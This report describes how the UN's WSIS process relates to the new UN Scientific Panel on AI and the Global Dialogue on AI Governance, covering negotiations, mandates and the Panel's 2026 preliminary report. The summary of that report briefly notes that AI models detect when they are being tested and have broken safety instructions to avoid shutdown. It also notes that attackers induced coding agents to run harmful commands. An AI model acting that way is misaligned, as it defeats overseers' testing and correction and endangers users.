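# The World Summit on the Information Society and the UN's New AI Bodies: How They Connect and Where AI Governance Should Sit

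## Two UN frameworks for digital cooperation

The United Nations has two frameworks for cooperation on digital technology. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was held in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, and the name now also covers the meetings, reports and agency work that grew out of it. The Global Digital Compact is an agreement that UN member states adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Both deal with artificial intelligence. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that member states had agreed to establish in the Compact, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In December 2025 it completed a twenty-year review of WSIS, known as WSIS+20, whose outcome includes paragraphs on AI. Governments, UN agencies and outside groups disagree about which of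 these frameworks or bodies should be the main home for AI governance.

### What governments decided in Geneva and Tunis

The governments that met in Geneva from 10 to 12 December 2003 were mainly concerned with access to information and communication technologies (ICTs), especially in poorer countries. WSIS's *Plan of Action* (2003) set targets for 2015, including connecting schools, hospitals, libraries and villages and bringing ICTs within reach of more than half the world's people. The targets were indicative, so no country was obliged to meet them. The plan also divided the work into eleven themes, called action lines, which still structure WSIS.

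Geneva left two arguments open: how to pay for all this, and who should govern the Internet. Governments asked the UN Secretary-General to have both questions studied before the second meeting, in Tunis from 16 to 18 November 2005, where they adopted WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). On money, they welcomed a voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund. It did not last. When Uganda's delegate asked two decades later why the fund had not continued, none of the UN officials who replied could give him the reason, as the transcript of UN DESA's *WSIS+20 UN Agencies Briefing* (2025) shows. (UN DESA is the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.)

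The Tunis meeting had more lasting effects on Internet governance. States agreed on a working definition of the term as the shared principles, norms, rules and programmes that governments, companies and civil society develop, each in their own role. They also called for a new discussion forum, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). But the same text described policy authority over the Internet as a sovereign right of states and called for "enhanced cooperation" so that governments could exercise it on an equal footing. WSIS participants have argued repeatedly since then over how much governments should handle among themselves.

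The summit gave civil society and business a larger role than UN meetings usually do. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, led the organising, and its *Report of the World Summit on the Information Society* (2006) counted more than 6,200 participants in Tunis from non-governmental organisations and civil society and more than 4,800 from business. Accredited groups could speak in the preparatory meetings and submit written contributions, but governments adopted the final documents. UN texts call this approach "multistakeholder".

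### Action lines and the route to the General Assembly

An action line is a heading under which UN agencies organise their work on one theme and report on it. Line C10, for instance, covers the ethical dimensions of the information society. In it, the governments in Geneva called on everyone involved to protect privacy and personal data and to act against abuses such as racism and child pornography, and they invited academics to keep studying the ethics of ICTs. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, facilitates C10. Facilitators promote coordination on their theme, support implementation and report on progress, according to ITU's *Action Line Facilitators*. UN DESA's *WSIS Action Lines and Facilitators* lists ITU as the lead on infrastructure and security, the World Health Organization on e-health and the Food and Agriculture Organization on e-agriculture. No line is specifically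 about AI.

The action lines came with no money of their own. In Tunis, governments wrote that the follow-up "should not require the creation of any new operational bodies", and that each agency should act within its own mandate and approved resources. At the 2025 briefing, Torbjörn Fredriksson of UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) said that in most cases the agencies have no dedicated funding for WSIS, and that nobody has fully mapped the money that goes into it. An action line is thus more a way to sort and report activity than a programme with staff and a budget. Even so, ITU has aligned its strategic and financial plans with the lines, and many governments have used them to draw up national digital strategies.

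Agencies coordinate through the United Nations Group on the Information Society (UNGIS). In Tunis, states asked the Secretary-General to establish the group within the Chief Executives Board, where the heads of UN organisations meet. In November 2025 UNGIS had 31 members and 17 observers. Its chair rotates every year, while ITU provides the permanent secretariat. According to ITU's *Highlights and Outcomes* (2026), ITU took over the chair from UNCTAD in July 2026, so it holds both roles for 2026–2027.

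Reporting to governments runs alongside this, through the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), an intergovernmental body with a secretariat at UNCTAD. Ángel González Sanz, of that secretariat, explained the steps to member states at the 2025 briefing:

1. Action line facilitators, the UN's regional commissions, the IGF and other parts of WSIS send in accounts of their work.
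2. The secretariat gathers these into a report by the Secretary-General.
3. Member states discuss the report at the CSTD session, with other stakeholders in the room, and prepare a draft resolution.
4. The Economic and Social Council, the parent body of the CSTD, adopts a resolution with guidance for the agencies.
5. The report also serves as background for the General Assembly's own discussion of ICTs for development.

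González Sanz was describing an annual cycle. A month later, states asked for a report every two years instead in Resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which closed WSIS+20. The guidance is not binding under either timetable, because each agency's own governing body still sets its priorities and budget.

### The WSIS Forum and the IGF

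WSIS has produced two large annual gatherings with similar names. The WSIS Forum, held in Geneva, focuses on carrying out the action lines. ITU hosts it and co-organises it with UNESCO, UNCTAD and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The July 2026 edition drew 78 ministers and deputy ministers and had more than 250 sessions, including working meetings of the facilitators, a roundtable of 46 regulatory authorities and a prize-giving for digital projects. At the end, the chair, Egypt's communications minister, presented a summary of the main messages in his own name.

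The IGF discusses how the Internet works as a shared global system and which public policies should apply to it. UN DESA provides its secretariat, and its annual meeting moves between countries, with Norway hosting in June 2025 and Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. Its policy networks and coalitions continue their work between meetings, and more than 170 national, regional and youth forums follow the same model. In Tunis, states allowed it to identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations", but gave it no oversight function and no part in the daily operation of the Internet. Its meetings produce no negotiated outcome, as the European Internet Forum, a Brussels discussion network, points out. Any influence it has comes from officials, engineers and companies taking up its ideas elsewhere.

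The IGF also had a temporary mandate for its first twenty years. According to the IGF, the mandate initially ran for five years, and the General Assembly renewed it for five more in 2010 and ten in 2015. Resolution 80/173 made the IGF a permanent UN forum. During the negotiations on the resolution, some states wanted a separate segment for governments, partly in response to the Tunis call for enhanced cooperation. Others feared this would weaken the meeting's multistakeholder character. *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, by CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy, describes the compromise. The IGF is to work on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders".

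### Reviews every ten years

In Tunis, states asked the General Assembly to review the whole of WSIS in 2015. In the December resolution that concluded the review, the Assembly called for renewed attention to training and regulatory skills in developing countries, asked for another working group on enhanced cooperation, and set the next review for 2025.

The WSIS+20 review took up most of 2025. The CSTD wrote a twenty-year report in April, a first draft of the outcome followed at the end of August, and the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/173 by consensus on 17 December. The Assembly cited figures showing that Internet use had risen from just over 15 per cent of the world's population in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025, but was only 23 per cent in low-income countries, against 94 per cent in high-income ones. That gap largely explains why the text still puts access and development first,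 with AI as one subject among many. States kept the action lines, the WSIS Forum and UNGIS, and asked for another overall review in 2035.

### Why a second framework

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a digital compact in 2021, four years before the next full review of WSIS. That timing is one likely reason states were willing to negotiate a second text, and the design of WSIS is probably another. Its action lines date from 2003 and mostly follow fields of activity, such as health, farming or the media, so no single line covers a technology that cuts across all of them. The Compact was also part of a larger political package, the Pact for the Future, which brought digital policy before heads of state and government in New York.

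Not everyone sees the older design as a weakness. At the 2025 briefing, UNESCO's Cédric Wachholz argued that AI raises problems in education, science and other fields, and that agencies can best address them within those fields, through the action lines. He suggested that every action line could report on AI as a cross-cutting topic. Resolution 80/173 is compatible with both views. In it, states called the Tunis arrangements a sound foundation and added that they must keep up with the evolution of the information society and stay coherent with the Compact.

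ITU's *WSIS Action Lines Facilitators Meeting* (2026) lists the Compact's five objectives. The first four are to close digital divides, widen the benefits of the digital economy, keep the digital space open, safe and respectful of human rights, and improve data governance. The fifth is to "enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity". Under this objective, states decided to create the Panel, to scientifically assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, and the Dialogue, for discussion among governments and other stakeholders. WSIS had no equivalent of either. The General Assembly will review progress on the Compact at a high-level meeting during its eighty-second session, in 2027.

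The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) supports the follow-up. Its coordinating role dates from UN budget decisions of December 2024. ODET and ITU co-chair a Working Group on Digital Technologies of more than 35 UN entities, which tracks what the UN has to deliver on the Compact and the related chapter of the Pact. Isabel de Sola Criado of ODET told member states in November 2025 that the group was solely responsible for 13 milestones and supported work on 58 more, and that it would end in 2027 under its terms of reference. She added that coordination cannot directly change the priorities of individual UN entities.

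### Where the two overlap

The two frameworks cover many of the same subjects. In 2003 governments aimed to have schools and hospitals online by 2015. In the Compact they again committed to connecting all schools and hospitals, and in Resolution 80/173 they repeated the promise for schools, with a 2030 deadline. A map of the Compact's commitments on UNCTAD's website assigns the work on schools and hospitals to Giga, a joint project of ITU and UNICEF, and to the existing WSIS bodies.

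The two frameworks also involve largely the same agencies, and often the same officials. ITU is the secretariat of UNGIS on the WSIS side and co-chairs the working group on the Compact side. UNCTAD helps facilitate the WSIS action line on e-business and two of the Compact's objectives, on the digital economy and on data. ODET is an observer in UNGIS. Fredriksson described a strong overlap at the 2025 briefing, saying that every organisation co-leading a subgroup of the working group was a member or observer of UNGIS.

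The lines of accountability are less connected. WSIS reports go through the CSTD and the Economic and Social Council, whereas the working group on the Compact answers to a steering committee for the Pact that the Secretary-General convenes, and its output leads towards the 2027 review. González Sanz warned that a proliferation of forums makes it harder for countries to take part, especially developing ones, since small delegations cannot attend every forum. CADE's *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation* reports that the Economic and Social Council had already recommended in 2025 that facilitators take the Compact's commitments into the action lines. In Resolution 80/173, the Assembly then asked UNGIS for a joint plan within existing mandates and resources. UNGIS presented its *Joint Implementation Road Map for WSIS–GDC Coherence* (2026) to the CSTD on 21 April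 2026. The roadmap aims to make the existing mechanisms work together without merging them.

| Body | Who created it | Who runs it | Where it meets | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | UN Charter | All UN member states | New York | Negotiates; adopted the Compact and Resolution 80/173 |
| Economic and Social Council | UN Charter | Elected member states | Mainly New York | Negotiates; oversees WSIS follow-up |
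| CSTD | UN member states, under the Economic and Social Council | Member states, with UNCTAD as secretariat | Geneva, yearly | Negotiates draft resolutions and advises the Council |
| UNGIS | Secretary-General, at the request of the Tunis summit | Rotating chair, with ITU as secretariat | No fixed seat; heads of agencies met in Geneva in July 2026 | Coordinates agencies and advises; does not negotiate |
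| WSIS Forum | ITU, with UNESCO, UNCTAD and UNDP | The same four agencies | Geneva, yearly | Discusses |
| IGF | Secretary-General, at the request of the Tunis summit | UN DESA as secretariat, with a multistakeholder advisory group | A different host country each year | Discusses; may make recommendations |
| ODET | UN budget decisions of December 2024 | UN Secretariat | Offices in New York and Geneva | Coordinates and supports; does not negotiate |

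## The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

States left the practical details of the Panel and the Dialogue out of the Global Digital Compact. They settled them on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has only twelve paragraphs. Neither body can make rules or address military uses of AI.

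### Choosing the Panel

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General publishes criteria, invites applications from anyone who meets them, and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly then appoints. Governments may nominate candidates, and he must give those nominations "due consideration" but need not accept them. He must also look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, a range of disciplines, and a balance of regions and of men and women. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

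Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and Panel members must keep their disclosures up to date. States did not specify which interests would rule someone out. An employee of an AI company who discloses the job can therefore become a member.

Applications closed on 31 October 2025, according to *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington. More than 2,600 candidates applied, about 65 for each seat. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by vote in February 2026. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists members from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines,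 as Co-Chairs. The resolution requires one Co-Chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The Panel's main duty is to produce an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It reviews existing research and does not run its own experiments. It can tell governments that tests of AI systems are unreliable, for instance, but it should not recommend a particular law. The Panel may also issue shorter thematic briefs, and its Co-Chairs can discuss their work with the General Assembly up to twice a year.

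States gave the Panel and the Dialogue no new budget. They asked the Secretary-General to support both within existing resources, drawing on staff across the UN system, including the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which coordinates UN agencies' work on the subject. They also invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute money, provided the contributions are public.

### The preliminary report

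The Panel met for the first time in March 2026. After one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings, it released its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. The United Nations (2026) described the report as a first evidence base, with a comprehensive report to follow in 2027.

The report covers seven domains:

| Domain | Main finding | One piece of evidence |
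|---|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | Capabilities are growing quickly, and progress may be accelerating | The length of some software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Tools built for one task bring measurable gains if local institutions can support them | An AI system in India helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease, within an existing care network |
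| Economy | Gains depend on investment in skills, data and reorganised work | Forecasts of the effect on productivity and output differ by a factor of ten |
| Security, systems and environment | AI is developing faster than the means of reducing its risks | Attackers got coding agents to run harmful commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | AI can persuade people at scale, whether or not its claims are true | Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive |
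| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Most languages are poorly served, and children face greater risks | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes |
| Management and governance | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few come with evidence that they work | Some have no measurement tools at all |

The Panel's main warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI systems can do. AI developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The tests are also becoming less reliable, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. In laboratory experiments, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. This shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it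 would happen in ordinary use. The Panel calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", meaning that by the time governments have good evidence of a harm, it may be too late to prevent it.

The Panel also reports on who controls the technology. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Citing UNCTAD, the Panel adds that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. It concludes that these countries would need their own computing power, trained people and capacity to regulate, because access to AI tools alone would leave them dependent on systems they cannot inspect or fully adapt.

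Much of the evidence on benefits is more conditional. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, the design of the AI tool mattered more than access to it. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than those without AI, and those who used a tutoring version that gave hints and led them through the steps did 127 per cent better. When the researchers tested the students later, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those without AI, while the tutoring version reduced this harm.

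The employment findings are harder to interpret. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel takes this as evidence that national institutions shape the outcome. That may be right, but the comparison is loose because the American figure covers only the youngest workers. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel says that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about the labour market. It also cannot say how much AI raises the risk of engineered pandemics, or whether existing governance instruments are effective.

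The three-month timetable led to some inconsistencies in the text. The executive summary compares old and new jobs starting from 1945, whereas the chapter on the economy starts from 1940 and specifies that the figure covers only the United States. Members broadly agreed with the report, but none had to endorse every point.

### Doubts about the Panel's independence

Panel members have the UN status of "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. But in practice they depend heavily on UN officials. ODET, headed by Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the Panel's secretariat. Rapporteurs for the preliminary report included staff from ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, contributed money or support in kind.

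A sceptic could also point to the report's treatment of the UN. The Panel starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for cross-border risks of this scale. It calls a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and suggests that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI may help poorer countries. These views suit the UN, which supports the Panel, and come close to policy advice. The Panel also relies in several places on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first author, Bengio, co-chairs the Panel.

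In reply, the Panel says it had full discretion over the content. The staff who helped with drafting came from the United Nations University and answered to the Panel on matters of substance. The donors' names are public, as the resolution requires. The Panel also presented the UN platform as a complement to existing summits and standards bodies. Its mandate includes using other people's assessments. These are reasonable protections, although the account of how they worked comes from the Panel and its secretariat. A better test will be whether future reports include findings unwelcome to the UN or the donors.

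### How the Dialogue works

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and is open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", such as companies, civil society groups and researchers. States listed seven topics for it in Resolution 79/325:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to AI applications, computing power and skills
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
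- the compatibility of different approaches to AI governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The meeting alternates between Geneva and New York and is always held alongside an existing UN event. In 2026 that was ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva. In 2027 it will be the New York forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. This spares small delegations an extra journey, but makes the Dialogue's dates depend on those of other meetings.

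The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each Dialogue, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary, which commits nobody to anything because governments do not negotiate it.

The Panel must present its annual report in a plenary session of the Dialogue, but participants do not have to endorse it or respond to it. Its findings can influence the discussion and, through that, the Co-Chairs' summary. The Panel, in turn, has said that it will take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and is ready to accept new tasks from member states. The Assembly encouraged UN agencies to consider the contributions of both bodies when helping countries build their AI capacity, but only within the agencies' own mandates and resources.

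### The first Dialogue, in Geneva

The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, became the first Co-Chairs. They held months of consultations and grouped the seven topics into four clusters, which the United Nations published as proposals before the Dialogue met. One cluster combined capacity gaps with open-source AI, and another covered safe AI and interoperability.

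The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Panel had an hour on the first morning, directly after the opening ceremony. Two hours of government statements followed, and the thematic sessions began in the afternoon. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities.

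Published attendance figures differ. This account uses those in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, which gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 other organisations. The UN's event page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also gives 163 countries. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* from FES Geneva, the local office of a German political foundation, gives around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, gives more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The higher totals may include people who registered but did not attend.

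The Co-Chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI can support development and innovation, provided that countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, so countries need sustained investment and cooperation.
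3. Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The agreement is broad, and few governments would object to any of these points. On human rights, it may be thinner than the summary suggests. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Türkiye, Japan or the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law. Omitting a subject from a short speech is not opposing it, and every state accepted human rights as one of the seven topics when the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. But the statements suggest that governments give the subject very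 different weight. The same analysis found more common ground on access to AI technology and the ability to govern it, and identified this as the theme most likely to produce actual commitments.

The Co-Chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). "Institutional forms" covers the question of which bodies should do the work. After a year of consultations and meetings, governments had a shared list of concerns but had not agreed on where to deal with them.

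### Is it only talk?

An obvious objection to the Dialogue is that nothing has to follow from it. In Resolution 79/325, states asked it to discuss cooperation and share best practices, but gave it no power to make decisions. EJIL: Talk! cautions that a dialogue has to be more than parallel monologues, and found very little in the Geneva statements about which forum should keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. Six months before the meeting, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) had called for an inclusive and action-orientated process. The programme included thematic sessions, but also long plenary segments for heads of delegation to present their national positions.

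Supporters answer that the UN offers something other meetings lack. In the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij points out that the G7, the OECD and the series of AI summits that began in Britain already discuss AI governance. He argues that only the UN brings in all countries on formally equal terms. He concedes that this makes agreement harder, because a universal forum tends to settle on whatever its most reluctant members will accept. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other ways to cooperate are shrinking.

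The Global Dialogue benefits the 118 countries outside the major AI governance discussions by including them, even if it produces no binding result. It is much less useful against the fast-moving risks that the Panel describes, because a yearly exchange of views is unlikely to change what AI developers do.

### The second Dialogue, in New York

The Dialogue's next meeting is on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed two UN ambassadors as its Co-Chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea. The Panel is due to present its next annual report at the meeting and has already begun to publish thematic briefs. De Mooij suggests that the Co-Chairs use the Panel's work to guide their consultations from the start, instead of waiting until the meeting to consider it.

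Williams and Cha have a harder task than López and Tammsaar did. They must write a summary and also hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will inform the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, where states may also decide whether to continue the two bodies' terms of reference. The Co-Chairs must consider the Geneva summary and contributions from companies, civil society and others, but it is up to governments to agree.

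In Geneva, the Co-Chairs could record a disagreement and move on. Governments that have to approve a common text will probably argue over its wording, including on human rights and the role of the UN. The resolution does not define "common understanding" or specify what the Co-Chairs should do if governments fail to reach one.

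## What formally connects WSIS to the new AI bodies

WSIS and the new AI bodies have few formal links, and most are weak. States connected them through four paragraphs on AI in Resolution 80/173, some coordination tasks for UN agencies, and the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, which will draw on both. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue belongs to WSIS or reports to it.

### Four paragraphs on AI

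Paragraphs 84 to 87 of UN General Assembly Resolution 80/173 deal with AI. States first "note" the approaches to AI governance they adopted in the Compact, then encourage partnerships on AI training and on access to open models, training data and computing power. Paragraph 86 gives UN agencies a task, and paragraph 87 concerns the Panel and the Dialogue.

States noted the Panel but welcomed the Dialogue. In UN drafting, "note" is neutral, while "welcome" expresses approval. The neutral wording did not affect the Panel's legal position, because the Assembly had already established the Panel in Resolution 79/325. But it was a cool reception, given that the Assembly had adopted that resolution by consensus less than four months earlier.

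The sentence on the Panel is also garbled. States note "the establishment … of the work that is under way to establish" the Panel, as if it did not yet exist. Only the selection of its members was still under way in December 2025.

The drafts show how this happened. The UN's first revision (2025), dated 7 November, welcomed the work under way to establish the Panel, wording that was grammatical but out of date. The UN's second revision (2025), dated 3 December, added a reference to the Panel's "establishment within the United Nations", a phrase close to the wording of Resolution 79/325, but kept the old words. The Assembly adopted the sentence uncorrected. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) used clearer wording on 21 July 2026, two weeks after the first Dialogue. Its *Assessment of the progress made in the implementation* (2026) welcomed the establishment of both bodies and cited Resolution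 79/325.

| Version | Compact's approach to AI | Panel | Dialogue | AI training and research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First revision, 7 November | Reaffirm | Welcome | Welcome | Secretary-General to create a research programme and a fellowship for officials |
| Second revision, 3 December | Reaffirm | Welcome | Welcome | Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to create a research fellowship and a fellowship for officials |
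| Third revision, 11 December | Reaffirm | Welcome | Welcome | Working Group and action line facilitators encouraged to map training, fill gaps and report to the Dialogue |
| Fourth revision, 13 December | Note | Note | Welcome | Working Group called upon to do this in consultation with the facilitators |
| Final text, 17 December | Note | Note | Welcome | As in the fourth revision |

The UN's third revision, issued six days before adoption, still welcomed the Panel. The UN's fourth revision (2025), issued two days later, switched to "note" for the Panel. It also switched to "note" for the Compact's approach to data governance and for the creation of ODET, the UN office that supports the Compact. The change therefore probably reflected reservations about the Compact's arrangements in general, although that does not explain why the text still welcomed the Dialogue.

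The drafts do not show who asked for the change. The United States is one possibility. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote and called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The vote was 117 to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

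### What governments wanted

Negotiators began with the zero draft, the first full version of the outcome, which went out with a letter dated 29 August 2025, three days after the Assembly created the AI bodies by adopting Resolution 79/325 (UN DESA, *UN Agencies Briefing to Member States*, 2025). The UK Government, in *UK inputs to Zero Draft*, asked for wording on AI that reflected the Compact more accurately and for more recognition of existing work by agencies such as UNESCO and ITU.

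The main disagreement was about how much WSIS should promise on AI. *WSIS+20* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, a British organisation that works on human rights and digital policy, describes the positions. The G77 sought stronger commitments on AI training and technology transfer for developing countries. The EU and others wanted WSIS to remain technologically neutral, with a framework that applied to digital technologies in general without special arrangements for each one, and they wanted the text to follow the Compact's approach to AI.

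Global Partners Digital judged that the outcome was closer to the EU's position, and the drafts support this. In the first revision, states would have asked the Secretary-General for a research programme "enhancing the work" of the Panel and building AI expertise in the global South, which would have been the most direct link between WSIS and the Panel in any version. The second revision turned the programme into a fellowship, gave responsibility for it to an existing group of agencies, and removed the reference to the Panel. It also removed a mention of the Secretary-General's report on voluntary funding for AI capacity-building.

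The G77 obtained one general sentence on technology transfer, outside the AI paragraphs. In it, states encourage transfers "on mutually agreed terms", so a company or government that owns a technology can refuse to share it. The developing countries did better on access, where wording on open models, training data and computing power was added after the first revision and stayed in the final text.

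Money was harder to agree on. The G77 wanted new ways to finance digital development, the United States opposed them, and the EU preferred to make better use of existing ones. States settled on an internal UN task force under ITU to assess the gaps and report to the CSTD in 2027. They attached no new funds to the AI paragraphs.

### The link from the AI side

UN General Assembly Resolution 79/325 does not mention WSIS by name. It comes closest in the preamble, which recalls several earlier resolutions, including 79/194 of December 2024.

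That resolution is the UN General Assembly's *Information and communications technologies for sustainable development* (2024), part of a yearly series that follows up WSIS. The link to WSIS is clearer from the 2025 resolution than from the title, because the 2025 text recalls both Resolution 79/194 and ECOSOC's latest assessment of progress on WSIS. The Assembly also adopted the WSIS+20 outcome under the agenda item with the same title as the 2024 resolution, but it dealt with the Panel and the Dialogue under a different item, on strengthening the UN system.

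Resolution 79/325 therefore refers to WSIS follow-up only indirectly. Recalling a resolution in a preamble creates no duties. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has to consult WSIS bodies, use the action lines or send its findings to the CSTD.

Their practical links are closer. ITU and UNESCO, which both lead WSIS action lines, jointly provide the secretariat of the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which can support the Panel and the Dialogue. In July 2026 the Dialogue was also held in the same week and city as the WSIS Forum, so delegates could attend both. In 2027 the two events will be weeks apart, with the Dialogue in New York in early May and the WSIS Forum scheduled for late June.

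### An example: AI training for officials

Paragraph 86 is the only place where states gave UN agencies a task that joins WSIS to the Dialogue. The states called on the Working Group to list the AI training that UN bodies already offer, look for gaps and help fill them, including through research programmes and a fellowship for government officials. The group had to consult the action line facilitators and report to the first Dialogue, which left it less than seven months.

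According to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, the group dates from October 2020 and has more than 50 member entities. ITU and UNESCO are also facilitators, so the duty to consult partly required them to consult themselves.

The UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI did produce the list. It is a page on the UN AI Resource Hub, an online directory, and the group presents it there as a response to paragraph 86. The entries range widely:

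- UNESCO runs a six-month programme for public officials in Africa and small island states, who apply its tools for AI ethics to problems in their own countries.
- UNDP has a data science fellowship for technology professionals, who work on development projects.
- The UN Institute for Disarmament Research trains women diplomats for talks on AI and international security, a field that partly falls outside the Dialogue's non-military remit.
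- An anti-trafficking project taught investigators in Mongolia to use AI tools in workshops that ended in June 2024, well before states asked for the list.

The closest match to what states requested is the Artificial Intelligence for the Public Sector Fellowship, which covers course fees for public employees and helps them develop ideas for AI-based services. But the Working Group lists it among the fellowships available within the UN system, not as a new one created in response to the resolution. The page contains no new UN-wide fellowship. Its programmes are sorted by type of activity, with no analysis of which countries or skills they miss, although identifying gaps was part of the task.

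The agencies' reading of the task had shifted before Geneva. States had asked for "an" AI fellowship for officials. In March 2026, ITU's *Report on the United Nations General Assembly's overall review* (2026) described the task as addressing gaps through "fellowships". Existing programmes could more easily satisfy the plural wording.

At the Dialogue, officials from UNDP and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction led the session on AI divides on behalf of the Working Group, according to a UN transcript. The group's list can help a ministry find a course, but it does not by itself create more course places, which many developing countries had wanted from the negotiations.

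### The road maps

UNGIS had the broader task of writing the joint road map for WSIS and the Compact. A small team led by ITU, UNESCO and the UN's regional commission for Western Asia started the work, according to UNGIS (2026).

The resulting seven-page *Draft Joint Implementation Road Map for WSIS–GDC Coherence* (UNGIS, 2026) adds little on AI. UNGIS maintains that AI is already an integral part of WSIS work, and matches AI governance, human rights and ethics to five action lines: infrastructure, security, the policy environment, ethics, and international cooperation. The list omits the action line on capacity-building, although training is the main subject of the AI paragraphs in Resolution 80/173. UNGIS describes the list as non-exhaustive, so the omission may not mean much.

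The road map also repeats the task in paragraph 86 and includes the Geneva Dialogue in its timeline. The Panel appears only in an annex, in a list of existing mechanisms. UNGIS does not explain how the Panel's findings should reach the facilitators, or who should act on them. The road map also treats the pairing of the Dialogue with ITU's AI for Good summit as an arrangement for every second year, whereas in Resolution 79/325 states agreed on it only for 2026.

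Governments were polite about the text but wanted more detail. Switzerland called it a first version and asked for a "2.0" with timelines and clearer responsibilities, according to the transcript in CSTD's *Consultation on the Joint Implementation Road Map by UNGIS* (2026). The UK, Austria and the EU made similar requests. ODET pointed out that the text left out the 2027 Dialogue in New York.

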